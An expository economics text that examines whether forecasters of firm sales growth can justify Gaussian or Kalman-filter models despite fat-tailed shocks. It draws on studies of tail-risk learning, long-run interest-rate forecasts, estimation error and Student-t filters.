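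A better estimator doesn't solve the problem for the variance. Lugosi and Mendelson also prove a lower bound on the error of any mean estimator when the variance is infinite, as it is for squared shocks with an exponent of 1.265. In the worst case, the error again shrinks no faster than about $n^{-0.21}$. Catoni similarly points out that nobody can estimate a variance at a predictable rate without assuming something about higher moments.

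An analyst who assumes that shocks follow a Student-t distribution avoids the worst case, because she can learn the distribution's scale from ordinary years. But the variance is the squared scale times ν/(ν − 2), where ν is the tail exponent. That multiplier is 7.7 when ν is 2.3 and 3.5 when ν is 2.8, so she may know the typical size of a shock quite precisely and still be unsure of the variance by a factor of two.

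### What to expect after an extreme year

To forecast growth well, the analyst needs to know whether its fat tails come from the temporary shocks or the persistent component. After growth of 10, the best forecast is about 0.1 in the first case and about 5 in the second. Next year's growth typically varies by only about 1.5 around its average, so seeing growth of 10 and the following year's growth just once could give her most of the evidence she needs to identify the right case. But any one firm has growth of 10 only once in 700 or 800 years.

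The difference between the best curve and a straight line is smaller and harder to see. After growth of 5, the line is about 0.41 too high. To estimate average growth after such years with a standard error of 0.2, she needs (1.5/0.2)², or about 56, of them. Growth beyond 5 in either direction comes about once in 130 years, so she would need around 7,300 years of data. Ordinary years, however many she has, say nothing about this part of the curve unless she makes assumptions that connect it to the rest. (Among 10,000 similar firms, she would find more than 56 such cases in a single year.)

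Comparing overall accuracy gives a less extreme figure because it also uses the small gaps in ordinary years. In the estimated model, the best forecast lowers the mean squared error by about 1.2%. If the analyst scores both rules with a Gaussian likelihood, each year adds only about 0.006 (0.012/2) to the log odds in favour of the curve, so reaching 20 to 1 takes about 500 years. Nearly half of that evidence comes from years with growth beyond 5, which are fewer than one in 100. A fat-tailed likelihood would speed this up, but she would still need centuries.

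So the same analyst might discover fat tails within a few decades but not live long enough to learn from one firm's data how the forecast should bend. She can learn faster if she makes structural assumptions. If she correctly believes that growth is the sum of a Gaussian persistent component and an independent temporary shock, she can use Tweedie's formula to calculate the forecast curve from the distribution of growth. She then learns about the tail of the forecast from the same data she uses to learn about the tail of the distribution, without waiting to see what follows dozens of extreme years. But her forecasts after extreme years will be badly wrong if the fat tails come from the persistent component rather than the temporary shock.

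### Fat tails, curves and persistence

Fat tails and non-linearity can each occur without the other, and they slow learning in different ways, but they appear in the defence as a single obstacle.

When the noise is Gaussian, standard methods estimate a smooth but otherwise unknown curve with an error that shrinks as $n^{-0.4}$, compared with $n^{-0.5}$ for a straight line. *Convergence rates of least squares regression estimators with heavy-tailed errors* (2017) shows that when the noise has fat tails, with finite moments only up to order p, the worst-case error of least squares shrinks at the slower of two rates, one set by the complexity of the curve and the other equal to $n^{-1/2 + 1/(2p)}$. For p near 2.53, the second rate is slower, at about $n^{-0.30}$. Robust methods can still achieve $n^{-0.4}$.

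| What the forecaster estimates | How fast the error shrinks | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| A straight line, Gaussian noise | $n^{-0.5}$ | 4 times |
| A smooth curve, Gaussian noise | $n^{-0.4}$ | 6 times |
| A smooth curve by least squares, noise with exponent 2.53 | $n^{-0.30}$ | 10 times |
| A variance, shocks with exponent 2.53 | $n^{-0.21}$ | 27 times |

Non-linearity alone is thus a fairly mild obstacle where data are plentiful. It becomes severe when the bend lies among extreme observations, because these are rare. The convergence rates for curves also assume that the noise is independent of the predictor variable. When the spread of the noise depends on that variable, least squares can converge arbitrarily slowly, even for a straight line. In sales growth, the spread depends on the latest observation, but only modestly.

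Persistence slows learning even when everything is linear and Gaussian. If each value keeps a fraction ρ of the one before, the average of n values is about as precise as the average of n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.95, a century of data is equivalent to fewer than three independent years. Sales growth is much less persistent because most of its variance is temporary. Thirty years of it are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Slow learning about persistence could be a good reason to be unsure of an economy's long-run growth, but it is little excuse for the sales analyst to ignore fat tails.

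## Two studies of slow learning: crises and long-run persistence

Larsen-Hallock and colleagues base their claim of slow learning on two macroeconomic studies, one about beliefs after a crisis and one about forecasts of interest rates and economic growth. Both studies find effects that last for decades, but neither addresses how long a forecaster would take to give up a wrong family of models.

### A smoothed histogram of past shocks

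In *The Tail that Wags the Economy*, Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2015) argue that US output stayed below its old trend for years after the 2008 financial crisis because the crisis changed what people thought possible. (The defence cites the published version, from 2020.) People in their model don't know the distribution of economic shocks, so each year they re-estimate it from all the shocks so far.

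They use a kernel density, which is a smoothed histogram:

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here the $x_i$ are the n past shocks, φ is the standard Gaussian density and h sets the amount of smoothing. The formula centers a narrow bell curve on each past shock and averages the curves. Although each curve is Gaussian, their average can have any shape, including fat tails or several humps.

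The main shock in the model is to "capital quality", the value of a unit of business capital divided by its value when firms installed it a year earlier. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated it for each year since 1950 from the market value of US companies' buildings and equipment. It stayed close to 1 for most of the period, then fell to 0.93 in 2008 and 0.84 in 2009, mainly because commercial property lost value.

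Estimated from data up to 2007, the probability of a value below 0.90 is almost zero. With data up to 2009, the same method puts it at about 2.5%, and the left tail has a hump around the values from the two crisis years. People in the model learn very quickly that a collapse is possible.

### Why the hump stays

Suppose a forecaster simply counts. Her probability of a crisis next year is p, the share of crises in her n years of data. If that probability is right, the share she can expect to find a year from now is

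$$\frac{np + p}{n+1} = p$$

So on average she expects her belief to stay where it is. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. Smoothing causes deviations from this property, but Kozlowski and colleagues find that they are tiny.

They simulated many possible histories from 2010 to 2039, drawing each year's shock from the distribution estimated in 2009, and then estimated the distribution again at the end of each history. The average estimate for 2039 was almost identical to the 2009 estimate and still had the hump.

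This result is partly built in, because futures drawn from the 2009 distribution include an occasional new crisis. If no crisis ever comes, the hump shrinks, but slowly. In the counting version, one crisis in 60 years of data gives an annual probability of 1.7%, and thirty quiet years reduce it only to 1.1%. If such a crisis happens once in 500 years, the forecaster needs 440 quiet years to reach the right estimate.

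In the full model, firms that fear another crisis borrow and invest less, and output settles 10.6% below its earlier level. Actual output in 2014 was about 12% below trend. When the researchers instead assumed that people knew the distribution from the start, and so learned nothing from the crisis, investment boomed after 2009 and the economy recovered. When they simulated a future without crises, the slump was almost as persistent over 30 years.

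The persistence also depends on how surprising the shock is. A shock of one standard deviation hardly changes beliefs, and its effects on output fade at nearly the same rate with or without learning.

### Longer memories and thinner tails

Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether people who remembered the Great Depression would have reacted less to 2009. Their data start in 1950, and they had no reliable figures for earlier decades, so they invented a longer history. They reused the shocks of 1950–2009 for 1890–1949 and made 1929 and 1930 as bad as 2008 and 2009. If people simply counted such years, a year like 2009 would then have doubled their perceived frequency instead of raising it from zero. Yet the slump was only slightly less persistent than with the data from 1950 alone, and the difference almost disappeared when people gave each observation 1% less weight for every year of its age.

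The results changed more when, in an appendix, the researchers made people fit a Gaussian distribution, as a dogmatic forecaster would. The crisis still lowered the estimated mean and raised the estimated variance, but the economy recovered faster when no further crises came. This is because people learn a lot about the variance from ordinary years, and in a Gaussian model the variance determines the probability of a collapse.

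In a rough calculation for this text, the probability of a value below 0.90 is 0.04% under a Gaussian with the sample's mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 2.5% under the kernel. Thirty quiet years would then cut the Gaussian probability by almost three quarters, while the counting forecaster's probability of a crisis would fall by only a third.

Kozlowski and colleagues therefore require a learning method that "does not rule out fat tails by assumption". They expect a Bayesian version of their model to give similar results only if it includes at least one parameter for tail risk and people start out quite uncertain about it. A dogmatic prior on a Gaussian family meets neither condition.

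They also applied the kernel to yearly US stock returns. The losses of 2008 and 2009 barely changed the estimated distribution, because the stock market had fallen steeply many times before. Similarly, analysts who pool sales growth across thousands of firms have already seen so many extreme years that they would learn little from one more.

Option prices give some support to the idea of lasting fear. Kozlowski and colleagues used them to calculate the implied probability that US stock returns would fall at least 30 percentage points short of their average. This probability averaged 9.3% in 1990–2007 and 11.2% in 2010–2015, a rise of 1.9 points, which is close to the model's 1.6. But people also pay more for protection when they become more averse to risk, and the researchers concede that aggregate data can hardly separate changes in beliefs from changes in preferences. In a 2018 follow-up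 paper, they linked the same fear of crises to low yields on government bonds. If forecasters' pessimism follows the business cycle, as in *Tail risk and expectations*, it should instead fade when the downturn ends.

### Forecasting interest rates since 1951

The forecasters in Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), *Learning About the Long Run*, learn slowly in a different sense. They update correctly, but their estimates can take many decades to reach the truth. (The *Journal of Political Economy* published the final version in 2024.)

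The study starts from professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills between 1981 and 2019. When the rate fell, as in 1985–1987, 1991–1993 and 2001–2003, forecasters kept predicting that it would soon go back up, and they were wrong in the same direction again and again. To explain this, Farmer and colleagues assume that forecasters think of the interest rate y as the sum of two hidden parts:

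$$y_t = \mu_t + x_t$$

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\sigma\,\eta_t$$

$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\gamma}\,\sigma\,\omega_t$$

A shock to the permanent part μ never fades, while the temporary part x keeps a fraction ρ of its value each quarter. The shocks η and ω are Gaussian, σ sets their overall size, and γ is the permanent part's share of the variance of new shocks. A forecaster who knew the parameters and both hidden parts would forecast $\mu_t + \rho^h x_t$ for h quarters ahead. These forecasters know only the form of the equations, and they use Bayes' rule to learn the rest from the interest rate.

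The model's forecasters start in 1951, when the Federal Reserve regained its independence from the Treasury. They believe that ρ is about 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and that γ is about 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so they expect most movements in interest rates to fade within a year or two. Farmer and colleagues chose these beliefs because they best reproduced the errors of real forecasters, but also defend them as reasonable for the time. Nobody in 1951 had seen anything like the rise and fall in rates that followed. The United States had spent most of its history on a gold or silver standard, and the yield on long-term British government bonds had never risen above 6% in more than two centuries.

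| Result for Treasury bill forecasts | Professional forecasters | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, four quarters ahead | −0.70 points | −0.51 points |
| Slope of errors on previous errors, one quarter ahead | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Slope of errors on revisions, one quarter ahead | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Slope of errors on revisions, three quarters ahead | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Slope of outcomes on forecasts, four quarters ahead | 0.86 | 0.84 |

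The match is good for a model with only four adjustable numbers. The model also reproduces a puzzle about bonds. If long-term yields reflect expected short-term rates, an unusually high long-term yield should tend to rise further, but in the data it tends to fall. In the model, the yield falls because forecasters keep lowering their estimate of the permanent part.

Farmer and colleagues also gave the forecasters of 1951 roughly the beliefs that the model's forecasters reach by 2019, with ρ at about 0.91. The slopes of errors on revisions hardly changed. At 0.34 one quarter ahead and 0.74 three quarters ahead, they were slightly closer to the survey than before. Much of the underreaction would therefore have appeared even if forecasters had started with decades of extra knowledge. The period contains one enormous rise and one enormous fall, and a forecaster with sensible beliefs would have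 underestimated both. The initial beliefs matter more for the bond puzzle, which the model matches much less well without them.

A second application covers the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of US economic growth from 1976 to 2019. The model has a similar mixture of permanent and temporary parts. It reproduces the forecasters' overreaction at horizons of four and five years. However, it fits less closely overall and greatly overstates their optimism two years ahead. Most of the estimated parameters barely changed in more than 40 years.

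### Seventy years with the right model

These forecasters could be making predictable errors because their model is wrong rather than because they learn slowly. Farmer and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which the model is exactly right. They generated 500 artificial histories of 275 quarters each, the length of the real data, with a true ρ of 0.95 and γ of 0.3. Forecasters started with beliefs about ρ centred on 0.4 and also underestimated γ. After almost 70 years, their average estimates of both were still well below the true values.

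The predictable errors depended on where the beliefs started:

| Initial beliefs about persistence | Slope of errors on revisions, one quarter ahead | Three quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Centred on the truth | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Too high | −0.52 | −0.53 |

(For beliefs that are too high, the researchers set the true ρ to 0.1 and centred the initial belief on 0.95.)

A forecaster underreacts if she expects too little persistence and overreacts if she expects too much. She could not have used this pattern to improve her forecasts, because she would have needed to know the true ρ to tell in advance which mistake she was making.

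The initial belief in these simulations was quite firm. Its standard deviation was 0.1, so the truth lay 5.5 standard deviations away, and the forecaster gave a ρ of 0.95 or more a probability of about one in 50 million. This alone does not explain 70 years of error, though. Suppose she could observe the temporary part x directly and knew the size of its shocks. Each quarter would then add about $1/(1-0.95^2)$, or 10.3, to the precision of her estimate, where precision is one divided by the variance. Her initial belief has a precision of 100, so after n quarters her estimate would be roughly

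$$\frac{100 \times 0.4 + 10.3\,n \times 0.95}{100 + 10.3\,n}$$

By this text's calculation, that is 0.84 after ten years and 0.93 after 275 quarters, so she would correct most of her mistake within a decade.

### Confounded learning

She learns slowly mainly because she sees only the sum of the two parts. If interest rates stay high for longer than she expected, the temporary part may be more persistent than she thought, or permanent shocks may be more common. Both explanations fit the same few years of data, so she raises her estimates of ρ and γ a little and remains unsure of each. When Farmer and colleagues nearly removed the permanent part and told the forecasters so, the forecasters learned ρ much faster, although it still took several decades.

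In *Learning about Consumption Dynamics*, Johannes, Lochstoer and Mou (2016) call it confounding when uncertainty about one quantity makes it harder to learn about another. They study a forecaster who tries to learn how US consumption grows in expansions and recessions without being told which quarters are which. If she knew, she could estimate the chance that an expansion continues by counting how many expansion quarters were followed by another, perhaps 93 out of 100. Because she doesn't know, she has to guess which quarters were recessions, and her guess depends on how long she thinks recessions last, which she is also trying to learn.

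In an earlier version of the paper, Johannes, Lochstoer and Mou (2013) simulated 1,000 economies for 209 quarters each to measure the effect. Forecasters who could see the state of the economy became much more certain of every parameter than those who could not. The difference was largest for the chances of moving between expansion and recession.

The defence omits a result from the same version. The forecaster also has to decide which of three model families is right. In one, good and bad quarters arrive at random, so a recession this quarter does not help her predict the next quarter. In another, expansions and recessions persist. The third adds a rare depression. When she gave each family a probability of one third in 1947, her probability for the random family fell towards zero relatively quickly. When she started 95% sure of it, she needed slightly more than half of the 62-year sample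 to abandon it almost completely. Learning about the depression family could have been even faster. Its probability was about 1% in 2009, but a single quarter in which consumption fell by 3% would have raised it to almost 50%.

This is the closest either line of research comes to learning about the family itself. It shows that a forecaster can reject a wrong family while she is still unsure of many parameters in the better one. But she needs data to do this. Half of the sample is more than 120 quarterly observations, while 30 years of one firm's annual results give an analyst only 30. She had also given the alternatives some probability from the start.

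### Would looser beliefs have forecast better?

Firm initial beliefs can mislead a forecaster for decades, but vague ones were not noticeably better overall when Farmer and colleagues tested them on the real interest-rate data. They centred the belief about ρ on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.32 and made almost every value of γ equally likely. Forecasts improved very slightly at short horizons and got slightly worse at long ones. The typical error, averaged over horizons, was virtually the same.

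With either set of beliefs, the model's typical error was about 3% smaller than the professional forecasters'. This is only weak evidence that the model forecasts better, because it uses the interest rate for the whole current quarter, while the professionals answer the survey around the middle of the quarter.

The comparison gives some support to keeping concentrated beliefs. Vague beliefs respond to the data sooner, but they also let noise move the estimates more, and here the two effects roughly cancelled out. However, both forecasters used the same two-part Gaussian model, so the comparison doesn't show how much a forecaster loses by leaving out a better model family.

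Farmer and colleagues deny that their results need very tight, "dogmatic" initial beliefs. This is fair for the interest-rate data. A forecaster who expects ρ to be about 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.07, gives about a one-in-300 chance to a value of 0.95 or more, and a few decades of data could overcome those odds. The denial is less convincing for the simulations, where the corresponding chance is one in 50 million.

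Farmer and colleagues use "dogmatic" to mean too sure of the parameters. Their forecasters are also dogmatic in Larsen-Hallock and colleagues' sense, because they give fat-tailed shocks zero probability. This assumption does no harm in the simulations, where every shock is Gaussian.

### Later work on long-run expectations

Crump, Eusepi and colleagues (2025) have since looked more directly at how professionals think about the long run in *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?*, a New York Fed report revised in July 2025. Using individual forecasts at short, medium and very long horizons, they find that forecasters use models with several variables, disagree about the long run, and do not expect the economy to return to a fixed average. Their forecast revisions fit a model in which each variable has a hidden trend and a hidden cycle.

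Crump and colleagues conclude that a model of expectations is misspecified if it uses only a variable's own past or assumes a fixed long-run average. The sales analyst's AR(2) does both. Forecasters of the whole economy may well think differently from analysts of single firms, but this finding makes it harder to assume that professionals in general rely on small autoregressions. The finding doesn't show that forecasters allow for fat tails, because a model with trends and cycles can still be linear and Gaussian.

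Disagreement could also reveal what forecasters believed before they saw the data. Farmer and colleagues cite Kenneth Singleton's 2021 address to the American Finance Association as work on both how individual forecasts differ from the average and how learning changes rational forecasts. Their model leaves out disagreement because it has a single forecaster, but they mention earlier evidence that forecasters disagree most about distant outcomes and keep disagreeing for years. This suggests that forecasters start with different beliefs, since those who merely had different news would tend to converge as the news spread.

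### Do the two studies support the defence?

According to the defence, learning is extremely slow when the world is non-Gaussian and non-linear. Kozlowski and colleagues study a world with fat tails, but people in it discover the tails as soon as a crisis arrives and then take decades to become less afraid. These people also treat shocks as independent from year to year, so they have no non-linear relationship between years to learn and no reason to forecast differently after an extreme year. Farmer and colleagues do find extremely slow learning, but their world is linear and Gaussian, and their forecasters already have the right family of models.

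Learning takes more than 70 years in Farmer and colleagues' simulations, even with the right linear model, because interest rates are so persistent. Learning about sales growth may not take longer still, even if the truth there is more complicated. Half of a temporary movement in interest rates lasts for more than three years in the simulations, and there are permanent movements as well. In the estimated model of sales growth, about half of the persistent part disappears in a single year. Farmer and colleagues say that forecasters learn quickly when a variable is not very persistent and its volatility is constant. Sales growth is not very persistent, though its volatility may not be constant. Fat tails can also speed up learning.

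Their mechanism also fails to produce the errors the defence was meant to explain. When all shocks are Gaussian and a forecaster's parameter estimates barely move, her average error is the same multiple of her revision whether the revision is small or large, so she either underreacts to all news or overreacts to all of it. Sales analysts, however, underreact to ordinary news and overreact to extreme news.

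An analyst who wants to defend a tight prior, however, can draw on both studies. Kozlowski and colleagues show that even a forecaster with a completely open mind will give a disaster almost no probability until she has seen one. Their flexible estimate, based on 58 years of data, missed the danger of 2009. An analyst who has only one firm's data, with no extreme year in it, is no better placed to judge the risk of a disaster.

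The forecaster has an excuse for being unsure about persistence, because it is confounded with the persistent part's share of the variance. In the sales model, the best linear forecast from one year's growth has a slope of about 0.13. The persistent part could account for 24% of the variance and keep 0.53 of its value each year, or it could account for 49% and keep 0.26. Both versions imply the same slope. They differ in the correlation between growth and growth two years earlier, but only slightly, at about 0.07 and 0.03. By this text's estimate, telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 3,500 years of one firm's data. Confusing them barely affects next year's forecast, because they imply almost the same linear rule.

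## What a simple wrong model costs, and when it forecasts better

Slow learning excuses a wrong model only if the forecaster has nothing better to use in the meantime. Step 3 of the defence is that she has nothing better, and two results from 2025 seem to support it. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues calculate that the Kalman filter's mean squared error for sales growth is only about 1.2% above the best possible. They also find that forecasters who have to estimate a better rule from past data need about 100 periods before it beats the filter on new data.

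### How small is 1.2%?

Next year's growth is mostly unpredictable, whichever rule the analyst uses. By this text's calculation, the 2025 estimates imply these errors:

| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always forecasts the long-run average | 2.31 |
| Uses the Kalman filter | 2.26 |
| Knows the true process | 2.24 |
| Also sees the persistent part directly | 2.15 |

The Kalman filter lowers the error by 1.9% compared with always forecasting the average, and the rational forecast lowers it by 3.1%. The filter captures only about 62% of the improvement that anyone could get from past growth. (The earlier R² of 0.625 between the two forecasts measures the same thing.) An analyst who only wants to know how far off she will be next year can ignore the difference. It matters more to an investor trying to predict growth better than others, because she can profit only from the predictable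 part and gives up more than a third of it by using the filter.

The loss also depends on how persistent the process is and how noisy the observations are. In an appendix, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues put the loss at almost zero when the persistent part keeps a tenth of its value each year, and at 3.6% when it keeps nine tenths and the tail exponent is about 2.5. A wrong guess about the persistent part does little harm if that part soon disappears. *Goggin's Corrected Kalman Filter* (2025) shows that a forecaster can trust the observation when there is very little noise and ignore it when there is a great deal, so a non-linear correction can help only at noise levels in between.

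Real analysts seem to lose less than 1.2%. Their fitted forecasts lie 29% of the way from the rational forecast to the Gaussian one. Squared error grows with the square of that distance, so they lose about 0.29², or 8%, of the 1.2%. That is about 0.1%, which agrees with the figure Larsen-Hallock and colleagues report.

### Why a better rule can forecast worse

A forecaster who knows the true process doesn't have to estimate anything, but an analyst does, and each parameter she estimates adds some error of its own. In an ordinary regression with n observations, each parameter raises the expected squared error on new data by about 1/n of the unavoidable error. Suppose that a simple rule's form costs it a fraction r of the unavoidable error, and that a better rule removes this loss but needs j more parameters. The better rule then forecasts better only if

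$$\frac{j}{n} < r, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{j}{r}$$

With r at 1.2%, adding one parameter reduces the loss by more than it adds in estimation error only after about 83 observations, and adding two does so only after about 167. An analyst who added two parameters with 30 years of annual data would incur a 6.7% loss from estimation error to avoid a 1.2% loss.

Larsen-Hallock and colleagues got their figure of 100 periods from a simulation of this kind. The better rule was the filter described earlier, whose response shrinks as the surprise grows. They estimated its two extra parameters from past data only, and the estimates were so noisy that their standard deviations were several times their means. It is reassuring that the formula gives a number of similar size even though it assumes well-behaved errors.

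With annual data, 100 periods for each firm is a century. Few firms last that long, and those that do are very unlikely to still be in the same business. Step 3 holds for an analyst who studies a single firm and starts with no knowledge of the extra parameters.

She can reduce estimation error by starting with a firm belief about the parameters, because the data then move her estimates less. This doesn't always help. In the interest-rate forecasts discussed earlier, firm beliefs did about as well as vague ones. They help if they are based on reliable evidence, such as the records of other companies.

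### How many forecasts would reveal the better rule?

Suppose the analyst runs both rules side by side and compares their squared errors. Let e be the better rule's error, V its mean squared error and δ the gap between the two forecasts, so that the simple rule's error is e + δ. In each period the squared errors differ by

$$(e+\delta)^2 - e^2 = 2e\delta + \delta^2$$

The first term averages zero if the better rule is the true conditional average. The second averages rV, which is the simple rule's extra error. The noise comes mainly from the first term, whose standard deviation is about $2V\sqrt{r}$. After n forecasts, the average difference divided by its standard error is therefore about

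$$\frac{rV}{2V\sqrt{r}/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{nr}}{2}$$

This reaches 2 when n = 16/r. The analyst needs about 1,300 forecasts for a difference of 1.2%, and about 16,000 for the 0.1% that real analysts seem to lose.

The figure of 1,300 forecasts is this report's own calculation. It assumes that both rules are fixed in advance, that errors are independent from one forecast to the next, and that the size of the error does not depend on the size of the gap. It also ignores the variation in δ², which is harmless when the gap is always small. In the sales model, however, the gap keeps growing with the size of the shock and δ² has an infinite variance, so 1,300 is only a rough guide. Even if every assumption held, she would have only an even chance of reaching two standard errors after 1,300 forecasts, and she would need about 2,700 for an 80% chance.

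(The earlier figure of 500 years was the time it takes the evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1 on average. At that point the noise in the log odds is still almost as large as the log odds themselves.)

A better rule can thus start to improve the analyst's forecasts after about 100 observations, but she would need at least another thousand to prove it from her own record. If she waits for that proof, she will switch far too late, so she needs evidence from elsewhere.

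### Thousands of firms

An analyst at a large bank already has that evidence. The 2025 sample contains about 122,000 firm-years, more than 90 times the 1,300 she needs. If they were independent, the difference between the rules would be about 19 standard errors. She could also have had enough data before 2025, since the smaller sample that Larsen-Hallock and colleagues used in 2022 has about 2,500 observations for 2005 alone.

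The observations aren't independent, because a recession hits many firms in the same year. The sample covers 24 years, with about 5,000 firms in each. If, within a year, the forecast errors of any two firms have a correlation of 0.1, and so do the gaps between the two rules, then the products eδ have a correlation of about 0.01. That is enough to reduce the 122,000 observations to the equivalent of about 2,400 independent ones. If both correlations were 0.2, only about 600 would be left, which is too few. The analyst can recover most of this loss by subtracting each year's average growth before she compares the rules. The S-shaped pattern in analysts' errors remains after that adjustment.

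Pooling also requires that the firms have something in common, and she should borrow only what they share. In the 2022 paper, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues let each firm have its own average growth and volatility, then assume that one process describes all firms after rescaling. Firms could still differ in how persistent their growth is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best weight on last year's growth varies across firms with a standard deviation of 0.1. An analyst who estimates one firm's weight from 30 years of data will typically miss by about 0.18, while the average weight of all firms misses by only 0.1. She does best to combine the two, with a weight of

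$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.18^2} \approx 0.24$$

on the firm's own estimate, which brings the typical miss down to about 0.09. As her record of the firm grows, she should rely on it more.

The case for borrowing from other firms is strongest for the response to extreme years, since one firm has few of them. Borrowing fails if extreme years have different implications at different firms. A steelmaker's record year may come from one huge order, while a young drug company's may be the first of several as its product reaches new countries. An analyst who applied the steelmaker's discount to the drug company would underreact. In 2022, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues found the S-shape in most industry groups, so the differences between industries are probably not large enough to rule out pooling. The analyst can check this by fitting the rule to half of the firms and forecasting the other half.

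Rescaling is harder for an analyst than for a researcher. The 2022 paper divides growth by a volatility measure that uses all of a firm's years, including later ones that an analyst would not yet have seen. An analyst who has seen only five quiet years will underestimate the firm's volatility and may treat its first ordinary setback as an extreme event. She can reduce this risk by using data from other firms here too, for example by starting from the typical volatility of firms of the same size.

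All of this takes less than a century. Step 3 is false for an analyst who can see other firms' results, though by a small margin if she cares only about mean squared error.

### A filter with one more parameter

Step 3 is also easier to believe if the only alternative to a Gaussian rule is an endless search through complicated models. The score-driven models mentioned earlier are a much more modest alternative. Harvey and Luati (2014), in *Filtering With Heavy Tails*, keep the structure of the Kalman filter but replace the surprise with a version that shrinks when the surprise is very large. If growth is measured from its average and $v_t$ is this year's surprise, the forecast is

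$$F_t g_{t+1} = \phi\,F_{t-1}g_t + \kappa\,u_t, \qquad u_t = \frac{v_t}{1 + v_t^2/(\nu s^2)}$$

where φ is the persistence, κ the strength of the response, s the typical size of a surprise and ν the degrees of freedom of a Student-t distribution. When ν is infinite, $u_t$ equals $v_t$ and the rule is the Kalman filter. The formula for $u_t$ comes from the slope of the Student-t log density, which shows how much more likely the latest observation would become if the forecast had been slightly higher.

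With s = 1 and ν = 2.53, the two filters treat surprises as follows:

| Surprise | Kalman filter uses | Student-t filter uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.25 |

A surprise of 10 moves the Student-t forecast about half as far as a surprise of 0.5. *Implicit score-driven filters for time-varying parameter models* (2025) proves for a closely related filter that, with the same settings, the Student-t update is always smaller than the Gaussian one. The fitted filter can still respond more strongly to ordinary news than the Kalman filter does, because the analyst estimates κ from data and extreme years no longer pull the estimate down.

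The analyst estimates only one more parameter, ν, and loses little accuracy if she turns out not to need it. When Harvey and Luati fitted the filter to 5,000 simulated samples of Gaussian data, every estimate of ν was at least 200, and at values that high the two filters are nearly identical. With 500 observations from a fat-tailed process, errors in the estimated parameters added about 1.5% to the squared error of two-period-ahead forecasts of the underlying level. They didn't test samples as short as 30.

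Harvey and Luati's application to British rail travel is closer to an analyst's problem, with a single quarterly series of 118 observations. The series covers strikes in 1982 and 1994 and the disruption after the Hatfield train crash in 2000. They estimated ν at 2.56, with a standard error of 0.55, almost the same as the estimate for sales growth. The filter's trend did not follow the disruptions and closely matched the trend from a Gaussian model in which a researcher had marked the abnormal quarters by hand. Without that manual correction, the Gaussian model implied that higher fares increase rail travel.

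An outlier can do similar damage to an autoregression. *Adaptive models and heavy tails with an application to inflation forecasting* (Delle Monache and Petrella, 2016) models US inflation with an autoregression whose coefficients change over time. In one quarter of 2008, consumer prices fell at an annual rate of about 9%. In the Gaussian version, this observation moved the weight on the previous quarter's inflation from about 0.8 to about −0.5. In the Student-t version, the estimate of long-run inflation hardly moved.

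The extra parameter, however, made almost no difference to the forecasts. From 1973 to 2012, the Gaussian AR(1) had a root mean squared error 12.3% below that of a standard benchmark one quarter ahead, and the Student-t version was 12.2% below. At horizons of one and two years, the Gaussian version was slightly more accurate. Delle Monache and Petrella's results therefore support the modest version of step 3, that ignoring fat tails adds little to average squared error, even when the forecaster has a better model available.

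The Student-t filter isn't exact for sales growth either. Its updates only approximate the Bayesian ones, and Hansen and Tong show that the error falls to about a quarter when the forecaster's prior variance halves. For sales growth that variance is 0.51, larger than the squared scale of the temporary shock, 0.37, so the approximation could be rough. But the analyst can improve on a straight line without an exact answer, and the computing required is no longer much of a reason to keep the line. The robust filter in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes* (2024) matches or beats earlier robust filters with much less computation.

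### Simple and complex methods elsewhere

Simple rules have often beaten better-founded ones in other fields, and defenders of simple models like to cite this. But the simple rules won for different reasons in different cases, and some of those reasons don't apply to the analyst who only refits her autoregression.

Clements and Hendry (1999), in *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series*, emphasize sudden shifts in the average of a series. Suppose growth has averaged 4% for decades and follows an AR(1) with a weight of 0.5 and a shock variance of 1. Then the average drops to 1%. A forecaster who keeps the old model will overpredict each year by 1.5 points on average, with a mean squared error of 3.25. Someone who forecasts that next year will be like this year has a mean squared error of 1.33, even though that rule was wrong both before and after the drop.

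In this example, the simple rule wins because it drops the old average at once. An analyst who refits to all the data so far adjusts slowly. After 30 years at 4% and five at 1%, she still puts the average at about 3.6%, although a higher estimated weight would offset part of the mistake. The success of simple rules after breaks is therefore an argument against her habit, and to some extent against the Student-t filter, which at first treats the new level as a series of outliers. Delle Monache and Petrella acknowledge that a Gaussian model can adapt faster after an isolated break.

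Estimation error is a better argument for simplicity, and the best-known case is portfolio choice. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 methods of choosing a portfolio with putting an equal share into every asset. None of the 14 was consistently better across seven datasets. They calculated that an investor with 25 assets would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before the textbook optimal portfolio could be expected to beat equal shares. This is even longer than the sales analyst's century because the investor has to estimate an average return for each asset and a covariance for each pair.

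A poor result for complex methods can also mean that researchers tried the wrong ones. Johannes, Korteweg and Polson found significant out-of-sample gains for an investor who used models that predict stock returns, but only if she allowed for both her uncertainty about the parameters and changes in volatility. They attribute much of the earlier failure of such models to ignoring both.

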